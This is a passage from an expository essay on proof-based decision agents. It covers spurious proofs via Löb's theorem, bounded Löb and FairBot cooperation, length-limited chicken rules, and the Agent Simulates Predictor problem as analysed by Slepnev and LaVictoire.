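3. The world returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent did not return anything else.
4. Steps 1 to 3 only require reading the three programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □X → X.
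5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q finds a proof, the agent returns 1, and the world pays 5.

Checking P more strictly would not help, because P contains no error. X is also true, but only because the agent acts on the proof of it.

Q can make the agent take different actions, depending on X. If X named action 2 and a payoff of 10 instead, the same five steps would lead the agent to take action 2. But X must name the correct payoff for its action. If X named a payoff of 7 for action 1, step 3 would fail, since the actual payoff is 5.

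In a comment on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Nesov says Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument, a behavior he calls "motivated skepticism", and because the agent acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary search would stop at the short, non-spurious proof that action 2 is best. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent needs more than a guarantee that its source of proofs returns valid ones.

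Another commenter proposed keeping the agent's source code out of the proofs and treating its output as an unknown variable. PA could then no longer prove what the agent does with a proof of X, so step 2 would fail. Slepnev replied that the agent has to recognise statements about its own output in order to check them, which seems to require its source code. The commenter answered that problems such as Newcomb's already mark where the agent's choice enters. The usual descriptions do mark this, but a world like Nesov's, where the predictor runs a different program that happens to return the same answer, does not.

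### A long computation in one branch

The same failure can occur without a deceptive Q. Suppose that the world performs a long computation before it pays the 10:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    long_computation()
    return 10
```

As the first section noted, the computation lengthens the honest proof for action 2 but not a spurious proof for action 1.

Slepnev's example of how this goes wrong is a proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs. This seems a sensible way to save effort. Written out, with the remaining choices filled in:

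```
def agent():
    for a in actions, shortest branch first:   # if equal, action 2 first
        for proof in proofs(PA, N):
            if proof shows, for some u,
               "agent() == a implies world() == u, and
                agent() != a implies world() <= u":
                return a
    return DEFAULT
```

The length bound is N. The computation makes the branch for action 2 longer, so the agent first looks for proofs that action 1 is best. If it finds one, it returns 1 without considering action 2. This can be proved in PA from the agent's code, as the Löb argument requires.

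The following lengths are invented. An honest proof that action 2 is best takes 300 symbols, plus c symbols for the computation. For action 1, the Löb argument works once the bound N reaches 2,000, and the spurious proof is then 2,000 symbols long. When N is below 2,000, the agent finds no proof that action 1 is best.

| Length bound N | No computation (c = 0) | c = 500 | c = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
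| 200 | Default action | Default action | Default action |
| 1,000 | Action 2, pays 10 | Action 2, pays 10 | Default action |
| 3,000 | Action 2, pays 10 | Action 1, pays 5 | Action 1, pays 5 |
| 10,000 | Action 2, pays 10 | Action 1, pays 5 | Action 1, pays 5 |

In the column for c = 500, raising the bound from 1,000 to 3,000 cuts the payoff from 10 to 5. With the lower bound, the agent finds no proof in favour of action 1, moves on to action 2, and finds the honest proof of 800 symbols. With the higher bound, it stops at the spurious proof. Raising the bound further doesn't help. For c = 5,000, the honest proof has 5,300 symbols and a bound of 10,000 would cover it, but the agent returns 1 before reaching it.

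N is part of the agent's code, so an agent with a different bound is a different program, and X is a statement about that program. The table therefore doesn't show a single spurious proof of 2,000 symbols that the agents with low bounds failed to find. With c = 500 and N = 1,000, the agent returns 2 and receives 10, which makes X false, so a sound theory has no proof of X of any length. With N = 3,000, the corresponding statement about the new agent is true and provable. Whenever we change the bound, we have to work out again what is provable. The exception is the honest proof, which uses only the code of the world and stays the same when N changes.

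If the long branch yields 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the best action, and an honest analysis would conclude X. But for c = 5,000 and N = 3,000, the honest proof of X is too long, because it has to work through the computation to show that the long branch yields no more than 5. The agent finds the spurious proof instead and takes the right action. It would have done the same if the long branch had yielded 10, so its success is no evidence that it can compare the two payoffs.

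The agent from Slepnev's 2010 post avoids this trap once the bound is large enough to include the honest proof for action 2, because it looks at every proof up to the bound before it compares payoffs. The drawback is that it has to finish the whole search.

It is less clear what happens to an agent that goes through all proofs from shortest to longest, whichever action they concern, and acts on the first one of the right form. When a reader asked whether someone could write a world that makes such an agent find a chosen spurious proof first, Slepnev did not know. Another commenter tried several constructions in which the world also searches for proofs, and Slepnev found gaps in them. PA can't prove from the code that a proof of X would make this agent return 1, because the agent might find a proof of something else earlier. One later version avoided the gap, but its world gave any agent 5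 for action 1 and 0 for anything else, so action 1 was the best choice anyway.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The example assumed that a spurious proof appears once the bound is high enough. Ordinary Löb's theorem does not establish this, because it requires PA to prove that if X has a proof of any length, then X is true. The agent ignores proofs longer than its bound, so PA can show only that □<sub>N</sub>X → X, where □<sub>N</sub>X means "X has a proof of at most N symbols". *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* raises this difficulty for a program that searches proofs of up to 10<sup>100</sup> symbols.

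In Slepnev's bounded version of Löb's theorem, there is a computable function f such that, for any theory T that includes PA, if T proves in n symbols that "if S has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then S", then T proves S. So the limit in the quoted statement, f(n), has to be far greater than n, the length of that statement's proof.

The argument starts from a bounded form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves in n symbols that it has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols. Take a program R that searches all proofs up to some length g(n), much greater than n, for a proof that R prints something or a proof that R prints nothing. If R finds either, it does the opposite of what was proved. Writing out R's run in T would then give a contradiction, using a number of symbols exponential in g(n). If f(n) is greater than that number, the n-symbol proof rules out such a contradiction,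 so T proves in little more than n symbols that R finds nothing and prints nothing. But R can find a proof this short, so it prints something, and T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem follows from the previous result if we add "not S" to T as an axiom. If a short proof of S would imply S, and S is false, then S has no short proof. The extended theory can therefore prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. By the previous result, the extended theory is inconsistent, so T proves S.

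For a bounded agent, it also matters whether the proof of S fits within the agent's bound. Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), is more useful here because it covers a whole family of agents at once. It concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose the theory proves, for every k, that □<sub>f(k)</sub>p(k) → p(k), where f grows fast enough. Then the theory proves p(k) for all k beyond some threshold.

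In the example, k is the length bound N, f(k) is simply k, and p(k) is the statement X about the agent with that bound. The proof for this case runs as follows, assuming that the theory can verify a proof in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length:

1. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than log k but slower than k, such as the square root of k log k. Construct a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
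2. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. The theory can check it and so prove that the proof exists. Combining this with ψ(k) itself gives a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k), plus the cost of the check, plus about log k. For large k, the total is less than k, so by assumption p(k) is true.
3. Step 2 has just proved ψ(k) for all large k, in a single general proof of fixed length.
4. To get a proof for one particular k, fill in the number, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) symbols. So ψ(k) has a proof of the required length, and p(k) follows by step 2.

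The theory thus has one proof that p(k) holds for all k above the threshold. A proof for a particular k has the fixed length of this general proof plus the symbols needed to write k. Since the agent's bound is k, the agent finds the proof when k is large enough. In the example, an agent that starts with action 1 takes the 5 at every bound above some threshold.

Critch counts length in characters because a three-line proof can have a line too long for any computer to store. The theorem also assumes that the theory uses binary numerals. In the traditional notation of PA, 5 is SSSSS0, so the numeral for k alone would use up the whole bound.

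### How large the bound has to be

Critch's own application is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program, FairBot<sub>k</sub>, reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies play each other, both defect if k is too small for any useful proof. But both cooperate for all large k, because a short proof of cooperation would make both copies cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them either expected both copies to defect at every k or gave an invalid argument that they would not.

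Here the self-fulfilling proof benefits both players, while in Slepnev's example it leaves the agent 5 worse off. The logic is the same in both cases, so a bound high enough to allow one effect may also allow the other.

When the two programs differ, a proof-length limit that ignores the length of the opponent's code may be too short, because a proof about a long program may have to include that program. The general version of FairBot therefore searches for proofs of length up to k plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Critch shows that, with a suitable allowance, any two programs that cooperate on finding such a proof will cooperate with each other once both their values of k exceed some threshold.

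The theorem does not give the threshold. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use the proof assistant Lean to verify the bounded theorem for a specific theory, PA with one extra axiom for the two actions. They also weaken one of Critch's assumptions by allowing the length needed to verify a proof inside the theory to be polynomial in the length of that proof instead of proportional to it. A polynomial bound is enough because the proofs in question have about log k symbols, and any fixed power of log k is much smaller than k when k is large. But parts of their argument show that a proof exists without giving its length, so they do not compute the threshold either.

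Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be if the assumption has a proof of k symbols. An explicit polynomial limit would, as Levine puts it, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Critch's proof compares growth rates inside the theory, as in the claim above that a total is less than k for large k. Levine wants someone to establish the comparison that the theorem needs, for a specific theory and way of encoding proofs, before anyone calculates a threshold for FairBot. Levine suggests starting with a weak theory and two simple programs, and recording the smallest bound at which they cooperate.

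*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) had already called for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. An existing program works out how proof-based agents without length limits behave towards each other. With such a logic, the program could also report the length bound each agent needs. Until someone obtains these figures, the 2,000 symbols in the example is an invented number. The theorem shows that the agent takes the 5 when the bound is high enough, but not whether a real computer could use a bound that high.

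### A chicken rule with a limit

The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action that it proves it won't take, blocks spurious proofs if the agent has a halting oracle. A computer has to replace the oracle with a search that stops at some length L:

1. For each action a, search all proofs of up to L symbols for a proof that the agent does not take a. If the search finds one, take a.
2. Otherwise, search all proofs of up to N symbols for payoffs, and act on them as before.

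The rule now guarantees only that a sound theory has no proof of up to L symbols that the agent avoids an action. Longer proofs still exist, such as the one that writes out the agent's whole run.

L has to be greater than N. Suppose the agent looked for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols that it avoids action 2, but looked for proofs of payoffs up to 10,000 symbols long. A 3,000-symbol proof that it avoids action 2 would not trigger the rule. A few more lines would turn that proof into a proof of a spurious payoff for action 2, which the second search would find.

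How much greater L has to be depends on the length of the honest proof. As the first section explained, proofs of an honest and a spurious payoff for the same action together prove that the agent does not take it. If both proofs have at most N symbols and joining them takes 100 more, the proof that the agent avoids the action has at most 2N + 100 symbols. Setting L to 2N + 100 therefore protects every action whose honest payoff can be proved in at most N symbols.

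This setting can fail when the computation is long. In the world with c = 5,000, an agent with N = 3,000 has L = 6,100. Suppose X had a proof of 2,000 symbols. X limits the payoff to 5 unless the agent takes action 1, but the honest proof, which takes 5,300 symbols, shows that action 2 yields 10. Combining the two gives a proof that the agent does not take action 2, with a length of 2,000 + 5,300 + 100 = 7,400 symbols. The rule searches only up to 6,100 symbols, so it misses this proof and does not exclude the case. If L were 8,000, the agent would find the proof and take action 2. That would make X false, so a sound theory could not have proved X in 2,000 symbols. The first search therefore has to reach far enough to cover the honest proof, even though the second search never reaches it.

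Replacing the oracle with a bounded search also changes what the agent's theory can prove about failed searches. A bounded search is finite, so if it fails, PA can prove that it fails by checking every case. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a proof that a statement has no proof of up to k symbols may itself need more than k symbols. An agent that has searched up to its bound without success may therefore be unable to prove, within the same bound, that a copy of itself will also find nothing. A failed search for a proof of a statement also does not prove that the statement is false.

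### Proof length and running time

A bound on length determines which proofs count but not how long the agent takes to find them, and an exhaustive search can be extremely slow even when the bound is small. If the theory's language has 50 symbols, there are 50<sup>n</sup> strings of n symbols, and the search has to test whether each one is a proof. For n = 100, that is about 8 × 10<sup>169</sup> strings. A computer that tested 10<sup>18</sup> strings per second for the present age of the universe would not quite finish the strings of 21 symbols.

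An agent with a bound of 1,000 symbols is therefore well defined, but nobody could run it as written. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do instead of running them, because those programs' searches are also finite but impractical to complete.

Faster hardware lets the agent search only slightly longer proofs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, making a proof one symbol longer multiplies the number of strings by 50, so a computer a thousand times faster extends the search by less than two symbols. The chicken rule takes a lot of computation for the same reason, since raising L to a little over twice N more than squares the number of strings the agent has to test.

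The long computation also adds much less to running time than to proof length. A computer can run a million steps in a fraction of a second, but a proof that writes out those steps has at least a million symbols, and an exhaustive search would never reach it. An agent that runs the branch's code can therefore learn its payoff almost at once, while an agent that only enumerates proofs can't.

With a limit on running time instead of length, the order of the search matters even for an agent that compares payoffs at the end. If the agent completes the search up to length N, it has seen every proof of up to N symbols, regardless of the order. If it runs out of time first, the proofs it has seen depend on the order. Suppose the honest proofs for actions 1 and 2 both fit within the length bound, but the agent finds only the one for action 1 before time runs out. It then takes action 1 and gets 5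 because it has no other payoff to compare, even though it found no spurious proof. To predict what such an agent will do, we need to know the order in which it generates proofs and how long it spends on each.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, so an agent can save time by accepting proofs from others, as the agent in Slepnev's example does. But Q searches through all proofs, which Slepnev noted in the comments takes exponential time. Slepnev had tried and failed to write a program that constructs the self-referential proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem, and asked whether this was possible. A commenter sketched such a program, in which Q argues that any valid proof from Q would make X true, and then that its own output is such a proof. Nobody in the discussion checked whether the sketch works. If it does, misleading an agent that accepts proofs from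 others would take little more computing time than writing out the proof.

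## Which side has more time and which has stronger axioms

In the worlds of the last two sections, only the agent searches for proofs. ASP adds a second search, by the predictor, for proofs about the agent. The agent and the predictor each have their own length bound and axioms, so we have to compare these before we can say what happens.

### Slepnev's model

In 2011, Slepnev turned Drescher's informal story into a pair of programs. The agent goes through all proofs of up to M symbols and picks the action with the greatest proven payoff. The predictor goes through all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M. If it proves what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. In return for its lower bound, the predictor gets an "epistemic advantage", an extra axiom that the agent's theory is consistent. Written out, with T for the agent's theory:

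```
def world():
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return predictor() + clear

def predictor():
    for proof in proofs(T + "T is consistent", N):
        if proof shows "agent() == 1": return 1000000
        if proof shows "agent() == 2": return 0
    return 0

def agent():
    theorems = every "agent() == a implies world() == u"
               that some proof in proofs(T, M) shows
    return the a with the greatest u
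```

The original description did not cover the case where the predictor finds no proof. When a commenter pointed this out, Slepnev suggested leaving the opaque box empty, and the last line of `predictor()` does so.

As before, A = 1 means that the agent one-boxes, A = 2 means that it two-boxes, and U is the payoff. Let b be the amount that the predictor puts in the opaque box, either 0 or 1,000,000. The predictor can reason as follows:

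1. The predictor's search ends after a limited number of steps. M is large enough for a proof that writes out all of them, so the agent will prove that the opaque box contains b.
2. The agent will therefore also prove A = 1 → U = b and A = 2 → U = b + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. Since it picks the action with the greatest proven payoff, it must have proved A = 1 → U = u for some u of at least b + 1,000.
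4. This u is not equal to b, so the two theorems about one-boxing together prove A ≠ 1.
5. T also proves A = 1, because the agent's run ends and a proof can write it out. That proof is far longer than M, but it exists.
6. T is then inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. So the agent two-boxes.

The predictor can go through these lines without knowing b. It only needs to know that the agent will find out what b is and respond the same way to either value. The argument refers to a very long proof without containing it, so it takes a fixed number of symbols plus the few needed to write M and N. If N allows a proof of that length, the predictor proves A = 2 and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then traces the predictor's search, proves that one-boxing yields 0 and two-boxing yields 1,000, and takes both boxes.

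A commenter asked why it matters whether the predictor reasons about the agent or runs it, if the forecast is accurate either way. Slepnev replied that the agent provably behaves differently in the two cases. The difference comes from line 1. In the ordinary problem, the predictor calls `agent()`, so a proof that contains every step of the predictor's run must also contain every step of the agent's run, including its search through all proofs of up to M symbols. No proof within the agent's bound is long enough, so the agent learns only what the world's code implies about each action, and it one-boxes.

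Someone else asked what happens if the agent proves that relying on any proof longer than N earns it only $1,000. One reply was that the agent could safely find the long proof as long as it didn't act on it, but that existing versions of UDT could not ignore a proof they had found. The first commenter suggested letting proofs use their own length as a premise, so that the agent would prefer a short proof that leads to $1,000,000. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do this by itself and said that his formalisation did not. Alex Mennen's algorithm, described in a later section, is one attempt to fix this.

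Another suggestion was for the agent to act as soon as it found a short proof that the predictor fills the box for a one-boxer, so that it never reached the simulation. Line 1 would then fail, and the predictor might be able to follow such a short run. But this agent has a different search order from Slepnev's, which collects every proof up to M before it compares payoffs.

### Why the predictor needs an axiom that the agent lacks

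A commenter called the predictor's extra axiom unfair and claimed that, without it, a consistent predictor could not find a proof of the agent's action. This holds if the predictor and the agent share a sound theory T. If the predictor found a proof of A = 2 with at most N symbols, the agent would find the same proof, because M is much larger than N. The agent could then derive a spurious payoff of any size for one-boxing, so it would one-box, and T would have proved something false. A proof of A = 1 would likewise make the agent two-box.

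The predictor needs a proof that the agent won't find. If the predictor's limit on proof length is lower than the agent's, it can have such a proof only if it has axioms that the agent lacks. The consistency of T is such an axiom, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Giving the agent a matching axiom that the predictor's theory is consistent does not restore fairness, because two theories that prove each other consistent are both inconsistent. Let S be the predictor's theory and T the agent's, and suppose each proves the other consistent. T can prove that if T were inconsistent, S would prove that inconsistency. Since S also proves T consistent, S would then be inconsistent too. But T proves S consistent, so T proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. The same argument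 works with S and T exchanged. In Slepnev's model, the agent therefore cannot know that the predictor's theory is consistent, and some people take this ignorance as a reason to two-box.

If the predictor has no extra axiom, its search fails to predict the agent's choice, and the payoff depends on whether it leaves the box empty or full by default. The agent can trace the failed search, so it knows what is in the box and takes both boxes. It gets $1,000 if the default is an empty box and $1,001,000 if the default is a full one.

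Another commenter wanted to make the problem more definite by having the predictor search only for proofs of one-boxing, as FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. Slepnev thought the UDT agent would still two-box, for the same reason as before, and that the agent would have to search one-sidedly too. For example, suppose the agent one-boxes if it proves the opaque box is full and two-boxes otherwise. If there were a short proof of A = 1, the predictor would fill the box, the agent would prove the box is full, and A = 1 would be true. By the bounded Löb's theorem, the predictor finds such a proof if N is large enough, and the agent gets $1,000,000. This agent simulates the predictor but does not use the result to take the extra $1,000.

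If the predictor also looks for proofs of two-boxing, an agent that conforms to the forecast would make either forecast come true. One commenter noted that the forecast then depends on the details of the predictor's search. The agent cannot both one-box and two-box, so a sound theory cannot prove that it does each, but the problem description alone does not determine which one the theory proves.

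### A lemma about ZFC and PA

In 2015, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire gave two cases in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. In both, one side uses PA, the weaker theory, and can search without limit, while the other uses ZFC, the stronger theory, but examines only proofs of up to N symbols. The case is called "agent trusts predictor" when the agent has ZFC and "agent simulates predictor" when the agent has PA.

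Both proofs use a lemma about an algorithm A that returns either 1 or 2. Suppose that ZFC can prove in about log N symbols that A finishes within N steps. Then ZFC can also prove in about log N symbols that

A = 1 ↔ □<sub>PA</sub>(A = 1),

where ↔ means "if and only if". The two directions need different arguments:

- **From right to left.** ZFC has a short proof of this, because it proves PA sound.
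- **From left to right.** If A returns 1, it does so after a limited number of steps, and PA can prove this by writing out the run. ZFC proves that such a PA proof exists, without writing out the run itself.

As in Critch's theorem, the logarithm of a number is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An agent that examines all proofs of up to N symbols runs for many more than N steps, but this makes little difference. If the theory uses 32 symbols, the agent tests about 32<sup>N</sup> strings, and an expression of that form is short enough to write down even when its value is enormous.

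The right-to-left direction needs only the consistency of PA. If PA proved A = 1 when A returns 2, it would be inconsistent, because A's run can be written out as a PA proof that A = 2. A consistency axiom was therefore enough for Slepnev's predictor, although ZFC proves much more about PA than its consistency.

### The agent trusts the predictor

In this case, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, however long. It stops at the first proof that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, and fills the opaque box only if the proof shows one-boxing. If it found no such proof, it would leave the box empty.

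The agent searches all ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and it does so several times. It looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000 and finally for $0. It takes the action in the first such proof it finds and two-boxes if it finds none. LaVictoire shows that this agent one-boxes for all sufficiently large N:

1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC proves in about log N symbols that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. The lemma also holds for two-boxing.
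2. ZFC can therefore prove A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. For large N, both proofs have fewer than N symbols.
3. Suppose the agent found a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. It would take that action. ZFC could write out the run and prove that U is 1,001,000, but by line 2 it also proves that U is either 1,000,000 or 1,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof.
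4. The agent now looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000. If it found one for two-boxing, it would two-box, and ZFC would prove both that U is 1,000,000 and that U is 1,000. So it finds only the proof for one-boxing, and it one-boxes.
5. PA proves A = 1 by writing out the agent's run. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The agent relies on PA's soundness in line 1. To show that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, it has to rule out the possibility that the predictor first finds a false proof that the agent two-boxes. PA cannot rule this out in general, because it does not prove its own consistency. ZFC can rule it out in a few lines, so the agent can rely on a prediction that it has no time to compute.

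The agent derives the link between its action and the forecast from the predictor's code, the lemma and its own code, without being given a rule for it. It cannot work out in advance that it will one-box, because line 3 uses the consistency of ZFC, which ZFC does not prove.

### The agent simulates the predictor

LaVictoire then swaps the two proof systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. If it finds neither, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent still makes one pass for each payoff, from $1,001,000 down to $0, but each pass now covers all proofs in PA. A pass that finds nothing would never end on an ordinary computer, so the agent needs a halting oracle to move on to the next payoff.

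ZFC can prove that this agent two-boxes, whatever the forecast:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can write it out. Whatever the predictor puts in the opaque box, PA proves that it is there.
2. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA then proves A = 2 → U = 1,001,000, so the agent's first pass finds a proof. If the agent acted on a proof of A = 1 → U = 1,001,000 instead, it would one-box and get only $1,000,000. PA would have proved something false. So the agent two-boxes.
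3. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA then proves A = 2 → U = 1,000. Neither action yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, so if the agent acted on a proof that promised either amount, PA would again have proved something false. The same holds for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000. So the agent two-boxes.
4. Lines 1 to 3 make a short proof in ZFC. For large enough N, the predictor finds it, concludes that A = 2 and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

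The predictor uses the soundness of PA in lines 2 and 3. Writing out the agent's search shows what the agent will learn, but it does not rule out that the agent one-boxes because of a false conclusion about the payoff. Here the predictor relies on the agent's theory, while the agent has no such assurance about ZFC and gets the forecast directly from its unlimited search.

Line 2 differs slightly from LaVictoire's wording. LaVictoire says that if the box is full, PA does not prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. But once the agent has found a proof and two-boxed, PA can prove A ≠ 1 from a record of that run, and therefore that one-boxing yields any amount. This proof is longer than the one the agent acted on, and the agent has already stopped. The argument needs only that the agent does not act on such a statement, and the soundness of PA ensures this.

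### How long a written-out run is

In proving the lemma, LaVictoire says that a run of N steps can be written out in a PA proof of at most CN steps, where C is a constant. A commenter objected that this count is too low if we measure length in symbols, as we must when asking how long it takes to check or find a proof.

The usual proof describes the machine's state, including its tape contents, after each step. After k steps, the tape can hold about k symbols, so describing it after every step from 1 to N takes about 1 + 2 + ... + N symbols, or roughly N<sup>2</sup>/2. The commenter was also unsure whether a proof can get from one description to the next in a constant number of lines, but would have been surprised if the proof's total length were not polynomial in N.

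The correction does not affect either of LaVictoire's results. The side with PA searches proofs of every length, so it finds the written-out run whether that takes CN symbols or N<sup>3</sup>. The side with ZFC never writes out the run, so its proof still has about log N symbols.

It does matter in a version LaVictoire mentions, where both sides have limits and one side's length bound is much higher than the other's. The higher bound has to cover the whole written-out run, so it must be at least the square of the number of steps if the theory writes out runs in the usual way. Slepnev's M has to meet the same requirement.

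### The version with two levels of oracle

LaVictoire also gave a version without length bounds, based on an idea from Jessica Taylor. In this version, the side with ZFC has a halting oracle, so the other side needs a stronger device to keep its advantage in computing power.

The agent that trusts the predictor now one-boxes only after its oracle reports that no ZFC proof exists that any action yields $1,001,000. PA can't prove that the report is true, because the report implies that ZFC is consistent, which PA does not prove. A predictor with an ordinary halting oracle for PA would therefore find no proof that the agent one-boxes, and it would leave the opaque box empty.

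The missing facts are all Π<sub>1</sub> statements, which say that every natural number has some property that a finite calculation can check. An example is "No number encodes a proof in ZFC that one-boxing yields $1,001,000." LaVictoire forms the theory PA+Π<sub>1</sub> by adding every true Π<sub>1</sub> statement to PA as an axiom. No computer can list these axioms, but a halting oracle can recognise them, so the theory works like PA with access to a halting oracle. A second-level oracle can decide whether PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves a given statement.

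The lemma now covers any statement φ that combines Π<sub>1</sub> statements using "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves it:

- If PA+Π<sub>1</sub> proves φ, then φ is true, because ZFC proves that PA+Π<sub>1</sub> is sound. The added axioms are true by definition.
- If φ is true, we can write it as a list of alternatives, each of which joins Π<sub>1</sub> statements and denials of Π<sub>1</sub> statements by "and". At least one alternative is true. Its Π<sub>1</sub> statements are axioms of PA+Π<sub>1</sub>. Each denial says that some number lacks a certain property, and PA can prove this by naming the number and doing the calculation.

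The agent's action depends on which statements ZFC proves, so "A = 1" and "A = 2" are combinations of this kind, and the two earlier arguments apply. An agent with a halting oracle for ZFC one-boxes against a predictor with a second-level oracle for PA+Π<sub>1</sub> and gets $1,000,000. If instead the agent has the second-level oracle and the predictor has the halting oracle for ZFC, the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes under either forecast, and the agent gets $1,000.

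The second oracle therefore gives the stronger computer access to the weaker one's failed searches. In the bounded version, PA could prove that a search failed by checking every case, but an unlimited search has infinitely many cases. The new version also doesn't need to require that N be sufficiently large or estimate how long a run takes. LaVictoire calls it the clean version, but it is further from anything that could exist. LaVictoire suggests that PA with added axioms for its own soundness could replace ZFC, although someone would then have to show that this theory also proves PA+Π<sub>1</sub> sound.

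### The four combinations

LaVictoire's two cases cover only the combinations where each side has one advantage. In the table, the agent has "more time" if it can write out the predictor's whole run within its own search, and "less time" if the predictor can write out the agent's run. The agent acts on the highest payoff it can prove, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it finds no proof.

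| Agent's time | Agent's axioms | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Stronger | The agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 | Proved by LaVictoire, with a length bound and with oracles |
| More | Weaker | The predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, and the agent gets $1,000 | Proved by LaVictoire in the same two settings; argued by Slepnev for two bounded searches |
| More | Equal or stronger | The predictor proves nothing about the agent, which two-boxes and gets $1,000 | Argued |
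| Less | Equal or weaker | Depends on how the predictor searches | Unknown if the predictor acts on the first proof of either action; argued to be one-boxing if it looks only for proofs of one-boxing |

The third row follows from the argument about copied proofs. The agent can prove whatever the predictor can prove in N symbols, because its theory includes the predictor's and its bound is higher. If the predictor could prove what the agent will do, the agent would find the same proof and do the opposite. The predictor's search therefore fails, the box stays empty, and the agent takes the $1,000. Compared with the second row, stronger axioms prevent the predictor from forecasting the agent's action but don't increase the agent's payoff.

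In the fourth row, suppose the agent searches PA proofs of up to N symbols and the predictor searches all ZFC proofs. If the agent one-boxes, writing out the run gives a PA proof that ZFC proves this. But if the predictor acts on the first proof it finds, the agent also has to show that no false proof of two-boxing comes earlier. The simplest way is to use the consistency of ZFC, which PA does not prove. A PA proof could instead check every shorter ZFC proof, but it would need far more than N symbols. If the agent proves nothing useful about either action, it falls back on its default, which in LaVictoire's program is two-boxing. Nobody has shown that the agent finds no other proof before falling back.

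The obstacle disappears if the predictor has an oracle and fills the box exactly when ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes. The predictor then ignores proofs of two-boxing. PA has a short proof that if the agent one-boxes, ZFC proves that it does, and so the box is full. The agent can therefore prove A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 without assuming that ZFC is consistent. It does not act on a proof that an action yields more, or that two-boxing yields as much, because it would then get less than the proven amount and PA would be unsound. So the agent one-boxes even though its axioms are weaker than the predictor's.

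With agents and predictors of this kind, an agent that has enough time to simulate the predictor will two-box whatever the axioms are. The axioms determine whether the predictor can foresee this choice. They can also make an agent with less time lose the million, but only if it needs to show that a stronger theory won't produce a false proof.

The limited predictor problem isolates the effect of time. Its predictor runs the agent for N steps instead of searching for proofs, and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't answered by then. An agent that takes longer finds the opaque box empty whatever it decides, but it could avoid the loss by answering sooner. In Slepnev's model, the predictor never waits for the agent's answer, and the agent loses the million because of what it will have learned by the time it chooses.

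### What it costs to simulate a predictor that searches for proofs

Requiring M to be much larger than N is demanding. Suppose the predictor's theory uses 32 symbols and N is 10. There are 32<sup>10</sup> (about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>) strings of length 10, and the predictor has to test them all unless it finds a proof first. A computer that tests a billion strings per second would need about 13 days. With N = 11 it would need more than a year, and with N = 12 about 36 years.

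Those figures apply to an agent that runs the predictor's code. Slepnev's agent has to find a proof that writes out the run, which takes far more computation. Even if testing a string took a single step, the predictor's run would take about 10<sup>15</sup> steps. By the commenter's count, a proof that describes the tape after each step could need around 10<sup>30</sup> symbols, so M would have to be about that large. The agent would then examine every string of up to 10<sup>30</sup> symbols, and the number of those strings has about 1.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> digits.

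A proof about a program also needs far more than ten symbols. At realistic proof lengths, the predictor could not finish its own search, and the agent could not simulate that search. The formal model therefore shows what follows if the agent can simulate the predictor, but no physical agent could do so by exhaustive search.

A predictor that finds the six-line argument directly would take much less computation to simulate. Drescher's predictor works this way because it reasons from an outline of how the agent decides. An agent that could follow the same outline would learn the forecast with little effort and without needing much more computing power than the predictor has.

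Some forecasts are also easier to confirm than others. If a predictor fills the box when it finds a proof of one-boxing with at most N symbols, the agent needs only one such proof to confirm that the box is full, and checking it takes little time. To confirm that the box is empty, the agent must show that none of the 32<sup>N</sup> strings is a proof of one-boxing. An agent with stronger axioms may have a shortcut, because if it can prove that it two-boxes and that the predictor's theory is sound, it knows that the search will fail. But a proof that it two-boxes would also let it prove a spurious payoff for one-boxing. An agent that acts on the greatest payoff it has proven therefore never finds this shortcut within its bound, provided its theory is sound.

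## Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

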